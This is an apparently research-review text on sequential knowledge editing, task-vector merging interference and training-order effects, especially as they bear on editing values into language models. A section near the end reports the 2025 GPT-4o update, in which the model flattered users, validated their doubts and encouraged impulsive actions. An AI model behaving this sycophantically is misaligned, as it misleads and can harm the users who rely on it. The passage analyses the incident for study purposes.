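In *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 CounterFact edits to LLaMA-3 (8 billion weights), 100 at a time, using either plain MEMIT or a version whose formula includes the earlier edits. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word, was 9.27 before editing. With the version that includes earlier edits, it rose to 9.70, and the edited model's top prediction matched the original model's 90% of the time. With plain MEMIT, perplexity rose to 54 million and the predictions almost never matched. Plain MEMIT also passed only 57% of tests on its own edits, where guessing would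 pass about half, compared with 99.9% for the other version.

Whether a model collapses depends on the model as well as the editor. On Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights), plain MEMIT, which keeps no record of earlier edits, raised perplexity only from 9.15 to 10.04. The version that keeps a record raised it to 9.39.

### Adding each edit to the record

The remedy is a small change to MEMIT's formula. MEMIT uses the table C to limit its effect on ordinary keys. Suppose the editor also adds the key of each edit to that table:

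Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ + kₜkₜᵀ

Here C₀ is the original table for ordinary text. The editor then makes edit t with

Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + (vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ) kₜᵀCₜ⁻¹

This reproduces joint editing exactly. The joint solution for the first t edits minimises the squared errors on all of them plus the penalty for disturbing ordinary keys. Setting the derivative to zero gives

WₜCₜ = W₀C₀ + v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vₜkₜᵀ

The same equation holds for the first t − 1 edits, and subtracting one from the other leaves

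WₜCₜ = Wₜ₋₁Cₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

Replacing Cₜ₋₁ with Cₜ − kₜkₜᵀ and multiplying by Cₜ⁻¹ gives the update rule. This method is recursive least squares, which statisticians use to update a fitted line as new data arrive without refitting it from scratch. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves the result for MEMIT with adjustable weights on new and old knowledge, and Wang and colleagues prove it for a family of editors that includes MEMIT.

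The joint equation contains only sums, so if the keys and targets are fixed, the same edits produce the same weights in any order. The record stays the same size however many edits it covers, at about 0.8 gigabytes per edited layer for LLaMA-3.

Both parts of the rule are necessary. The table makes changes smaller along directions that earlier edits have used. The residual, vₜ − Wₜ₋₁kₜ, must come from the current weights so that the editor corrects only the remaining error. A one-weight example in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* shows why. The weight starts at 0, C₀ is 1, and every edit has key 1 and target output 1. Suppose the editor always measures the residual from the original weight, so the residual stays at 1. If the editor also doesn't record keys, each edit adds 1/2, and the output reaches 500 after 1,000 edits. Recording the keys reduces the additions to 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and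 so on, which total about 6.5. With both the record and the current residual, the output after 1,000 edits is 0.999.

The two studies disagree about AlphaEdit because they define this residual differently, and each derivation is correct for the residual it assumes. Wang and colleagues define it from the current weights and conclude that AlphaEdit already matches joint editing. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* classifies AlphaEdit as an editor that records past keys but lacks the correction, and reports that it fails on LLaMA-3 after about 2,000 single edits. However, *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* found that AlphaEdit still held 90% of its edits on LLaMA-3 after 4,000.

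### When the equivalence holds

The keys and targets must stay fixed throughout the sequence for the result to match a joint edit with the original targets. If the editor calculates each new target on the latest model, the sequence still matches a joint edit, but one with the recalculated targets. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences between their sequential and joint results to this recalculation and describe them as slight. The differences were slight on Qwen2.5 but larger on LLaMA-3, where MEMIT with the record of earlier edits scored 95.3% on paraphrases in sequence and 88.3% jointly. On facts about neighbouring subjects, it scored 80.0% in sequence and 87.5% jointly.

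The proof also assumes that the editor changes one layer, or several layers whose edits do not affect each other. MEMIT's usual procedure violates this assumption, because a change to layer 4 alters the keys that reach layer 5. The effect was small when *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* tested it with 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B. Joint editing succeeded on 92.1% of the edits, while sequential editing succeeded on 89.7% with targets from the original model and 93.8% with targets from the latest model.

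Rounding errors can matter more. In a test on the same model with independent layers, joint editing succeeded on 91.3% of 10,000 edits, but a fully recursive version of the equivalent method succeeded on only 81.2%. The success rate returned to 91.3% when the method stored the running sums and recalculated the weights from the original model at every step, instead of updating the latest weights.

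### The price of overlapping keys

In the two-edit example, edit 1 is meant to produce output 1 on the key (1, 0), and edit 2 is meant to produce output 0 on the key (0.6, 0.8). Applying the edits in either order spoiled one of them. Now suppose the second edit must leave the output on the first edit's key unchanged.

If edit 1 comes first, W becomes (1, 0). Edit 2 can then change only the second weight, because changing the first would alter the output on (1, 0). It must set the second weight to −0.75. If edit 2 comes first, it changes nothing, and edit 1 can then move W only along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8). Moving 1.25 along that direction gives (1, −0.75), so both orders now reach the same solution as joint editing.

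The joint solution requires a larger change than edit 1 alone, with weights of length 1.25 instead of 1. For these targets, the length is 1/sin θ, where θ is the angle between the keys. It rises from 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 to about 7.1 at 0.99, because producing different outputs for two nearly identical keys requires large weights. Those weights also change the outputs for other inputs. With a second key of about (0.99, 0.14), the solution is (1, −7.02), so the output for an unrelated key (0, 1) changes from 0 to −7.02.

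The price also depends on what the edits ask for. With targets t₁ and t₂ and a cosine of c, the squared length of the joint solution is

(t₁² − 2ct₁t₂ + t₂²) / (1 − c²)

The table gives the length for three pairs of targets.

| Cosine between keys | Targets 1 and 1 | Targets 1 and 0 | Targets 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 7.09 | 14.14 |

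Overlap makes edits cheaper when they agree and much more expensive when they conflict.

MEMIT's penalty discourages very large weights, but it also makes the edits miss their targets. Suppose C₀ has 0.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the targets are 1 and 0. Joint editing gives outputs of 0.87 and 0.07 when the cosine between the two keys is 0.6. When the cosine is 0.99, the outputs are 0.52 and 0.43, so the layer hardly distinguishes the two cases.

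An edit's key can also overlap with the keys of ordinary text. *ManiEdit* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the least disturbance an edit must cause to ordinary outputs as ‖r‖²/(kᵀΣ⁻¹k), where k is the edit's key, r is the change the edit needs, and Σ is an average table of ordinary keys, like ROME's C. If Σ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, this minimum is four times as large for the common key (1, 0) as for the rare key (0, 1). The paper's editor, also called ManiEdit, therefore attaches an edit to the words in a passage whose keys are most unusual. This raised the word overlap between the model's answers and the intended text by 4.6 points on average.

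### Projection, rotation and trimming

The usual explanation for AlphaEdit's durability is null-space projection. If the keys from ordinary text have no component along some direction, an editor can change the layer's response to that direction without changing its response to ordinary text. AlphaEdit finds the directions along which these keys have the smallest components and keeps only the part of each update that acts on those directions.

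To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues kept the projection but removed the record of earlier edits. They required LLaMA-3 to retain only the latest edit, so losing earlier ones would not count as failure. The model still produced strings of brackets and place names, and its score for judging film reviews fell to zero. The score was 0.846 when the researchers restored the terms for ordinary keys, which AlphaEdit omits on the assumption that a projected update does not affect those keys. Each update does have a small effect, and without those terms the editor never corrects the accumulated error. Projection alone is therefore not enough to keep a sequence of edits stable.

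ManiEdit instead projects away from the keys of earlier edits. It starts with every direction available and, after an edit with key k, updates the projection P:

new P = P − P k kᵀP / (kᵀP k)

This removes whatever part of k was still available. It generalizes the rule that gave (1, −0.75) in both orders. Each edit uses up at most as many directions as it has keys. ManiEdit does not enforce the rule exactly, because its final update also includes the penalty for ordinary text, which can reintroduce a component along old keys. Even so, after 500 edits that each taught Qwen2.5 a long passage, accuracy rose from 93.8% to 94.2% on film reviews and fell from 83.6% to 82.5% on judging grammar.

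*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* introduces MOSE, which multiplies the weights instead of adding to them. It replaces W with QW, where Q is an orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. MOSE chooses the Q that brings the edited outputs closest to their targets while moving the outputs for preserved knowledge as little as possible. Q leaves every singular value of W unchanged, so the norm and condition number stay the same. After 4,000 edits to LLaMA-3, MOSE retained 98.9% of facts, while MEMIT retained none. On edits to concepts, which are closer to values than facts are, MOSE retained 78.6% and AlphaEdit 70.1%.

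But a steady norm and condition number do not guarantee that a model still works well. The same study multiplied a weight matrix by a series of random orthogonal matrices, and both numbers stayed constant, as the mathematics requires, even though random rotations would scramble every value the layer returns. MOSE was also less robust on longer material. When Liu and colleagues used it to teach Qwen2.5 long passages, the model's scores on three language tasks fell to nearly zero within 500 edits.

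Some methods only trim each update. According to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, trimming an editor that keeps no record of earlier edits postpones collapse by only a few hundred edits. Wang and colleagues point out that trimming discards part of every edit and these losses accumulate. Their correction carries the discarded part into the next edit. When they kept only the largest 20% of entries in each update, 60.1% of edits succeeded without the correction and 98.5% with it.

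They also tested the method of Ma and colleagues, which compresses the largest singular values. Once MEMIT kept a record of earlier edits, the compression never took effect, because the matrix no longer became badly stretched. The stretching in plain MEMIT therefore comes largely from ignoring earlier edits.

### Ten thousand edits

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* has the most demanding comparison, with 10,000 edits made one at a time. It tested three versions each of MEMIT, AlphaEdit and EMMET (an extension of ROME). The versions that kept no record of earlier edits typically failed within a few hundred edits. Those that recorded past keys but lacked the correction to the residual lasted for thousands of edits, although MEMIT's weights grew suddenly at around 6,000 edits and its performance fell sharply. The versions equivalent to joint editing remained usable through all 10,000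 edits.

The study also measured leakage, the unintended change in a layer's outputs for ordinary keys:

leakage = ‖(Wₜ − W₀)K₀‖

K₀ again contains the keys from ordinary text. The equivalent version of MEMIT had the least leakage on all three models for which the study reports it, while leakage from the other versions kept growing.

With the equivalent version of MEMIT, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer for 98.8% of edits after 1,000 edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Its scores on four general tests changed by no more than three points over that range. Joint editing also succeeded on 91.3%, so the decline came from the number of edits, not from making them in sequence.

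The study's theory predicts the same ranking. If residuals are bounded, the upper bound on weight growth rises only with the logarithm of the number of edits when the editor records keys alone, and stays fixed with full equivalence. But these results assume that the edits' keys cover every direction. Keys in LLaMA-3 have 14,336 entries, so 10,000 single-key edits cannot do that. The experiments support the ranking, but the proof does not strictly apply to them. On Qwen3-8B, the norm of the first edited layer still rose from 170 to 212 between the first thousand edits and the last.

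Keeping a record of earlier edits does not prevent all loss of capability. After Wang and colleagues made 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3, the model still preferred the new answer in 98.5% of cases, but its score on facts about neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 61.4%, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.562 to 0.360. Qwen2.5's MMLU score did not fall. A record can make sequential edits as safe as making the same edits jointly, but making 10,000 edits jointly may also be harmful.

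### When a new edit reverses an old one

When an editor keeps a record of all earlier edits, developers find it harder to reverse one. Suppose one edit sets the output on a key to 1 and a later edit sets it to 0. If the record retains both, and the penalty for disturbing ordinary text is negligible, the least-squares solution is their average, 0.5. If developers had made the first edit nine times, a single reversal would lower the output only to 0.9.

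Wang and colleagues deal with this by removing the old edit from the record before adding the new one. For a direct reversal on the same key, the joint equation gives

change = (v_new − v_old) kᵀC⁻¹

C already contains the key, so it stays the same. (As printed, their general formula subtracts the new target where the derivation requires the old one, so a direct reversal would have no effect.) The editor must have stored the old target and be able to identify the edit to withdraw.

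Their experiment tested removal by requiring the model, at each step, to learn the latest edits and forget the previous ones. All four models learned at least 99.7% of the latest edits. LLaMA-3 preferred the false answer for only 8.4% of the forgotten edits, close to the 7.9% it showed before any editing. An exact record can therefore make an edit almost fully reversible, which helps if a developer later regrets it.

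Recognising a contradiction is harder. The framework detects one when two edits have the same key, but different wordings of a question produce slightly different keys. If the editor misses a conflict between keys with a cosine of 0.99, it tries to satisfy both edits, which produces the longest weights in the table above, with a length of 14.

### What value edits would need

To apply this remedy to values, an editor would first have to identify their keys. The last word of a subject supplies the key for a fact, but honesty matters in situations that may have no words in common, so a value might need many keys. If it needed 1,000 unrelated ones, strict projection would use up 1,000 of the 14,336 directions in a layer of LLaMA-3, and fourteen such values would nearly fill it. If the situations shared a few directions, projection would use up far fewer. Isolating each case completely is not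 a good alternative, because a value would be of little use if it worked only in the exact situations used to teach it. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* reports that after 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3, GRACE, an editor that stores edits in a lookup table outside the weights, gave the new answer to every edited prompt but to only 13.8% of paraphrases.

The editor would also need a known target output. A factual edit has one, such as "Rome", but value training usually compares or scores whole answers, many of which may be acceptable. The editor can compress all past edits into fixed-size tables because it minimises a squared error. The DPO loss is not a squared error, so those tables cannot exactly replace the old preference pairs. Wang and colleagues exclude direct fine-tuning from their guarantees. They suggest that their principle could extend to methods such as AlphaSteer, which uses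 a similar regression to steer a model towards refusing harmful requests, but they did not test it on a sequence of such changes.

Finally, value edits would have to overlap little, or agree where they overlap. Helpfulness and harmlessness training can call for opposite responses to the same request. When they do, the editor must either use large weights to separate similar cases or accept a compromise between them. Keeping a record of earlier edits cannot remove this conflict, because it also arises when the edits are made jointly.

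## Interference between edits that are added together

Developers can also combine edits without making them in sequence. In task arithmetic, they train each edit on its own copy of the same base model, subtract the base weights from each result, and add the differences back to the base. Write θ₀ for the base weights and θ_A for the weights after training on edit A. The difference, u = θ_A − θ₀, is the edit's task vector. If v is the task vector of a second edit, the merged model is

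θ₀ + αu + βv

where α and β set the strength of each edit.

Addition gives the same result in either order, and neither edit is trained on a model that the other has changed. Order dependence therefore cannot arise as long as developers add all the task vectors at once instead of merging one task at a time. Any difference between the merged model's behavior and the sum of the edits' separate effects then comes only from interference.

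Merging is close to joint training only early in training. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, proves that after one step of gradient descent on a full dataset, a task vector is the negative gradient of that task's loss times the step size. Adding the vectors is then the same as taking one training step on all the tasks together. From the second step on, the gradient for each task is taken at a different point, so the merged model differs from the jointly trained one by an amount that depends on the square of the step size and on how sharply the loss curves. The proof assumes plain gradient descent with a fixed step, whereas developers train language models on small batches with adaptive steps.

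### The cross-term

Let L be the model's loss on some test, g its gradient at θ₀, and H its Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. To second order,

L(θ₀ + u + v) ≈ L(θ₀) + (g·u + ½uᵀHu) + (g·v + ½vᵀHv) + uᵀHv

Each bracket approximates the effect of one edit alone, and the cross-term, uᵀHv, is the interference. *When Are Nearby Experts Composable?* (Ji, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact version for smooth losses, in which uᵀHv is averaged over every combination of the two edits between zero and full strength. *DisTaC* (2025) points out that such a cross-term can be positive or negative, so interference can help or harm.

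Interference can do harm even when edits agree, as in the two-weight layer from earlier. Suppose both edits now have a target output of 1, on the keys (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Training each edit separately from zero weights gives the weights (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (1.6, 0.8), which outputs 1.6 on both keys instead of 1.

If the loss is half the squared error on the first key, it starts at 0.5. Edit 1 alone removes all of it, and edit 2 alone removes 0.42 because it also raises the output on that key to 0.6. These reductions add up to 0.92, but merging the edits reduces the loss by only 0.32, to 0.18. The difference of 0.6 is the cross-term. Each edit also raises the output on the other edit's key, so adding them together overshoots the target. Making the edits in sequence overshoots less, with an output of 1.24 on the first key, because the second edit corrects only the error that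 remains after the first. Joint editing gives exactly 1 on both keys.

The two edits don't interfere in the layer's output, where their effects of 1 and 0.6 add up to exactly 1.6. Whether two edits interfere therefore depends on the scale used to measure their effects.

### Measuring interaction in language models

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, used the scores that a language model assigns to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. If two edits did not interact, the merged model's scores would be

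scores with u alone + scores with v alone − scores of the base model

The researchers measured each of these on a real model with the edits at the same strengths as in the merge. A single task vector can have effects out of proportion to its strength, but the prediction already includes them, so any remaining discrepancy comes from combining the pair.

They measured the discrepancy with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. They averaged it over prompts and 36 combinations of strengths, then divided by the average divergence between the merged model and the base to get the interaction ratio. A ratio of 5% means the average discrepancy is one twentieth of the merged model's average divergence from the base.

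The main experiment used LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion weights), each trained on mathematics, code, general instructions or safety. The safety adapter, trained on answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, is the closest to a value edit. The researchers rescaled all the task vectors to the same length so that differences in size could not explain the results. They then merged the code adapter with the safety adapter and, separately, with the mathematics adapter, and compared the two merges.

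On code prompts, the interaction ratio was 6.0 percentage points higher for code plus safety than for code plus mathematics. On mathematics prompts, the difference was 0.1 points, indistinguishable from zero. The two tests used the same merged models and differed only in the prompts. The difference on code prompts also appeared in smaller and larger Qwen models, in Llama-3.1-8B and after training all the weights of the smallest model, ranging from 4.4 to 9.5 points.

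To test whether the pattern was predictable, Zhu and colleagues wrote down predictions before training new adapters for summarisation and translation. They expected the new tasks to interact more with safety or general instructions than with mathematics. All eight comparisons matched the predictions when averaged over six kinds of prompt, but only three did on mathematics prompts alone. The comparisons share adapters, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent results would be. Their significance test had only twelve possible arrangements, so even eight correct predictions give p = 0.083.

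The ratio measures how far the merged model departs from the additive prediction on only the first token of the answer. It does not measure whether the departure is harmful, so a high ratio for code plus safety is not evidence that the merged model has become less safe.

### How a formatted test can miss interference

Developers often test a model with prompts in the template they used to train it. Zhu and colleagues gave their merged models 60 public code prompts in three formats. Without a template, the contrast between code plus safety and code plus mathematics was 6.9 points. In the instruction template used to train the adapters, it fell to 0.3 points. In a chat template the adapters had never seen, it was 12.5 points, although the researchers had predicted that this template would hide the contrast too. When they ran the code the models wrote, the results were compatible with both no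 interaction and a moderate one.

A follow-up, Zhu's *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), explains the fall in the ratio. It found that the training template increased the denominator, the merged model's departure from the base, from 0.025 to 0.32, while the interaction itself did not shrink. For example, if the interaction were 0.002 in both formats, it would be 8% of the departure without the template and 0.6% with it. The departure is larger with the template because the adapters have learned to respond strongly to their training template.

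A developer who tests only in the training template could therefore approve a merge whose task vectors still interact on raw prompts. But this finding comes from merging two task vectors, and when Zhu merged six, the ratio in the training template rose from 0.003 to 0.82.

### Merges that fail without interference

The follow-up also tested whether interaction is what makes merges fail. At each layer, Zhu calculated a cross-term for the model's internal state:

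state with both edits − state with u alone − state with v alone + state of the base

Subtracting the cross-term from the merged model's state while it ran removed about 19% of the measured interaction for code plus safety, averaged over five depths. Nearly all of this reduction came from the later layers. When Zhu removed the cross-term at early layers, the remaining layers rebuilt it almost exactly.

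Some merges had collapsed, losing most of their ability on a task. When Zhu removed the cross-term at the last layer of the smaller model, the code score did not change. In a seven-billion-weight model, removing the cross-term recovered at most 4% of the lost performance. Changing the strength of the edits did change behaviour. Zhu concludes that the edits' separate displacements of the model cause the collapse, and that the interaction accompanies the collapse but does not cause it. The evidence covers one kind of adapter, and in the larger model only one of three training runs met the strict criterion for collapse.

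The helpfulness that Bhandari and colleagues' model lost to harmlessness training, with next to no interference, fits the same pattern. Ji and colleagues give a minimal example of how this can happen. Let a model have two weights, x and y, both starting at zero, with scores

score on A = x − 2y
score on B = y − 2x

Edit A raises x by a small amount ε, and edit B raises y by ε. Each improves its own score by ε and lowers the other by 2ε. Interference is exactly zero because the scores are linear, but adding the two edits still leaves both scores ε below the base. A developer who checked each edit only on its own task would have seen two improvements.

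The interaction ratio also poorly predicts which merging method works best. In one set of collapsed merges, Zhu compared four methods against a common additive prediction. The methods' ratios differed by at most 0.015, but their behaviour scores differed by 0.6 to 0.9. Measures based on the models' internal states, including the distance between the merged model's states and those of the singly edited models, ranked the methods correctly at both model sizes.

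### Why a right angle does not make edits independent

The two edits in Ji and colleagues' example are at right angles, since one changes only x and the other only y. Störk (2026), in *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning*, derives an exact formula showing that independence requires something other than right angles between task vectors, although researchers often treat right angles as a sign that edits won't interfere.

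Suppose a model turns each input x into a fixed list of features φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x), where only the weights w can change. Training on task A has brought its loss to zero, apart from noise that no weights could remove. If the weights then change by Δ, the loss on A rises by exactly

½ ΔᵀΣ_AΔ

where Σ_A is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over A's inputs. The proof is short. The change alters the output on input x by Δ·φ(x). The loss is half the average squared error, so it rises by half the average of (Δ·φ(x))², which is the formula written out.

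Σ_A is the same kind of table as C, which ROME uses to protect ordinary text, but Σ_A describes the inputs of task A. The formula holds whether Δ comes from a later round of training or from adding another task vector. In the two-weight example, the formula gives ½ × 0.6² = 0.18, the loss that remained after merging.

The new edit leaves A intact only if Δ·φ(x) is zero on essentially all of A's inputs. The angle between Δ and A's task vector does not appear in the formula. For example, let A's task vector be (1, 0) and Δ be (0, 1), so that the two are at right angles. The new edit does no damage if every input to A has features (1, 0), but if every input has features (1, 1), it shifts every output by 1 and the damage is 0.5.

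Parallel edits can also interfere less than perpendicular ones. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, considers two tasks whose loss has a different curvature along each weight. Suppose the curvature is 0.1 along the first weight and 10 along the second, and task A's vector lies along the first. Adding a second vector of length 1 raises A's loss by 0.05 if it is parallel to A's vector and by 5 if it is perpendicular. The angle between two edits is a reliable guide to interference only when the loss is equally sensitive in every direction.

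Störk's formula is exact only while the features stay fixed. For a linear output layer, its predictions matched the measured forgetting to machine precision in 160 random pairs of tasks. In deeper networks with every layer training, the correlation between the two could fall to about 0.4. The fix is to replace Σ_A with the Hessian averaged along the path from the old weights to the new:

2 ∫₀¹ (1 − t) H(w + tΔ) dt

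This makes the formula exact again if the old weights were at a minimum of A's loss. But a developer can calculate the average only once Δ is known, so it is more useful for explaining damage than for forecasting it. Störk also extends the result to the loss that language models use. If the model had learned A's answers perfectly, forgetting equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between its old and new predictions on A's inputs, which measures how much the new edit changes the model's answers where the old edit applied.

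This makes the breadth of a value edit important. Crisostomi describes a sufficient condition for task arithmetic to work, which is that each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. An edit to a single fact can come close to meeting this condition, but an edit to something as broad as honesty is unlikely to. When two values require different answers, some of the interference is unavoidable. In one of Störk's simulations with conflicting tasks, ordinary training raised the loss on the first task by 13.94, and protecting the first task left a loss of the same size on the second.

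### What a low cosine can still tell us

Task vectors are usually compared by their cosine, which is often near zero by default. *Mostly Reading* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.0066 over 11,175 pairs of LoRA adapters trained on different documents. LoRA starts from random matrices, so by the paper's calculation even two adapters driven by identical gradients could have a cosine of only about 0.0018. Nearly perpendicular DPO gradients for two values should be interpreted with similar caution.

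The default cosine varies between settings. In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026), adapters for the same model and task that differed only in random seed had an average cosine of 0.424. Cosine can therefore detect shared learning in some settings, although that paper also warns that a low value does not establish independence.

Forcing updates to be perpendicular does not seem to be enough either. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) made them exactly perpendicular, and the adapters' meanings still did not separate cleanly. In *PermDoRA*, Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026) found that angles only weakly predicted how well merged adapters answered factual questions. However, the merged models answered only about 0.5 to 1.2% of the questions correctly, which left little variation to predict.

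Some evidence points the other way. McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model on easy computer tasks and another on harder ones. Their task vectors had cosines of 0.06 to 0.10, and merging them worked about as well as joint training. The test had only 168 tasks, and the trained models completed 12 to 16% of them, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. McClendon also describes an experiment in which Xiong and colleagues increased the cosine between task vectors while holding performance on each task fixed, and the merged model collapsed. This is good evidence that a high cosine can be harmful, but it does not show that a low one is safe.

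Ji and colleagues tested how much cosine similarity helps in choosing which edits to merge. They made random changes to a model's weights, kept those that improved a task, and looked for pairs that would improve two tasks at once. Over 525 trials on five models, choosing pairs by their separate test scores succeeded 49.1% of the time. Considering cosine as well raised this to 50.5%, and using the overlap between the main directions of change in each layer raised it to 53.1%. They do not claim these gains are statistically significant. At best, cosine helps a little once a developer has tested each edit on both tasks.

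So far, measures weighted by inputs or curvature have not done much better, though in theory they should. When Moayedikia tested one on a transformer, it correlated with the damage from merging no more strongly than the plain length of the displacement did. This may be because curvature is hard to estimate in a large network, since the exact formula needs a table far too big to compute.

The size of the edits may be a more practical warning. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, score a merge before building it by

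score = c√(I/K)

where K is the number of task vectors, c is the strength applied to their average, and I is the variance between them at each weight, averaged over the weights. They chose a threshold using 22 merges, then predicted the outcomes of 14 more and got 12 right. The failures can be severe. Two Qwen2.5 specialists, one for mathematics and one for code, scored 84.4 and 81.8 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, but their merge scored 22.0. Counting how often task vectors push a weight in opposite directions, which several merging methods try to correct, predicted damage in the wrong direction.

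For two task vectors of the same length r, the total variance is r²(1 − cosine)/2, so this score shows more disagreement between perpendicular vectors than between parallel ones. A low cosine is therefore not reassuring by this measure. The length r matters more, because doubling it quadruples the variance at any angle. A developer combining value edits seems to have more reason to worry about large edits at high strength than about the angle between them.

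### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's later explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a process that resembles task arithmetic in one respect. Its developers often test many small training changes separately, then combine them in one model. This update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that they "may have played a part in tipping the scales on sycophancy when combined".

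One of OpenAI's changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This differs from adding task vectors because the changes were combined during training, so each could affect what the model learned from the others.

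The combined model did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy. The lack of such a test also weakens the claim that each change was harmless alone, because a change can look beneficial on tests that do not measure the behaviour it makes worse.

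The published account therefore fits at least three explanations. The feedback reward could have caused most of the problem by itself, several small increases in sycophancy could have added up, or the changes could have interfered and produced more sycophancy together than the sum of their separate effects. OpenAI initially blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in a statement that *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, and this is closest to the first explanation. OpenAI's account doesn't report the experiment needed to tell the three apart, which would involve training a model with every combination of the changes (eight models for three changes, including one with none) and measuring sycophancy in each.

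## When the order of edits changes the result

Adding task vectors to a base model gives the same result in any order. When one edit is trained on top of another, the result usually depends on the order, because the second edit starts from weights that the first has changed. For small edits, a short calculation shows why the two orders give different results and how large the difference is.

### Two small steps

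Suppose edits A and B are each one step of gradient descent with step size h, starting from weights θ. Let g_A be the gradient of A's loss at θ, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, and let H_A be the Hessian, which describes how that gradient changes as the weights move. g_B and H_B are the same quantities for B.

The step on A moves the weights to θ − hg_A. At this new point, B's gradient is approximately g_B − hH_B g_A, so a step on B takes the weights to

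θ − hg_A − hg_B + h²H_B g_A

The opposite order ends at

θ − hg_A − hg_B + h²H_A g_B

Subtracting one from the other leaves the order effect:

(A then B) − (B then A) ≈ h²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two updates. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning from a backward error analysis perspective*, identifies it as a source of harm when a model learns tasks one after another. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, proves that the error in the formula shrinks in proportion to h³ if the losses are smooth.

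We can check this on the two-weight layer from earlier, using half the squared error as the loss. At the starting weights (0, 0), edit 1 has gradient (−1, 0), and edit 2 has gradient zero because the layer already outputs its target. Only H_B g_A remains, which equals (−0.36, −0.48). With h = 1, this is the difference between the weights that the two orders produced, (0.64, −0.48) and (1, 0). The match is exact because the curvature is constant in this example.

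For any two edits to such a layer, the Lie bracket equals

c(r_B k_A − r_A k_B)

where k_A and k_B are the keys, c is their overlap, and r_A and r_B are the remaining errors (target minus current output). As with forgetting, the effect vanishes when the keys are at right angles, or when they coincide and the two edits want the same output.

Sweeney shows that the loss on some other test E differs between the two orders by about h² times the dot product of E's gradient and the Lie bracket. When those two vectors are at right angles, both orders give nearly the same loss on E, even though the resulting weights differ.

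### From single steps to real training

*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (Kwapong, 2026) checked the formula on small image classifiers. The measured gap between the two orders was within about 1% of the prediction at step sizes of 0.01 or below, and within about 12% at 0.1.

Sweeney tested it on language models by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on pairs of datasets in both orders and comparing the resulting losses on a third. When the model took one step on each dataset, the formula correctly predicted the better order in 98.1% of cases for SFT and 98.9% for DPO. With 20 steps on each, the accuracy of predictions calculated before training fell to 73.1% for SFT and 72.2% for DPO, compared with about 50% for guessing. These runs used plain gradient descent and trained only a small part of the model. AdamW, the optimiser developers normally use, uses earlier gradients to adjust each step,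 which the derivation doesn't account for. In 1,020 trials with AdamW and 20 steps per dataset, the prediction was right only 57.1% of the time. The formula is therefore more useful for explaining why order matters than for predicting the outcome of a long training stage.

The calculation could still help a developer choose an order. It needs three gradients and two Hessian-vector products, which take much less compute than running both orders for 20 steps. With three datasets to arrange, Sweeney's method found the best of the six possible orders in 87.5% of 200 trials. Sweeney also suggests choosing a test E that measures a capability the developer wants to protect. For value edits, E could be the loss on a set of requests the model should refuse.

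Order dependence is also closely related to forgetting. In the two-weight example, making edit 2 last lowers the output on the first key from 1 to 0.64, and the outputs of the two orders on that key differ by the same 0.36. In every classifier Kwapong tested, the amount of task A that the model forgot and the difference in A's loss between the two orders had rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00. Kwapong notes that this is almost true by construction, because a model that learns A last does well on A, so the difference between the two orders is the damage that B does when it comes afterwards. If each edit is trained to completion, a developer who has measured forgetting has already measured most of the order effect on the earlier edit.

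The Lie bracket predicts this damage poorly when the model has only half learned A. On three sets of well-learned tasks, the bracket's size early in training on B had rank correlations of 0.70 to 0.81 with the eventual forgetting, in the setting where forgetting was slow. On a classifier that had reached only 78% accuracy, the correlation was −0.12. A's gradient was still almost as large as B's, so moving along A's slope caused much of the damage. Developers who stop a value edit early to avoid overdoing it may also leave the edit only half learned.

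### Why smaller steps are not enough

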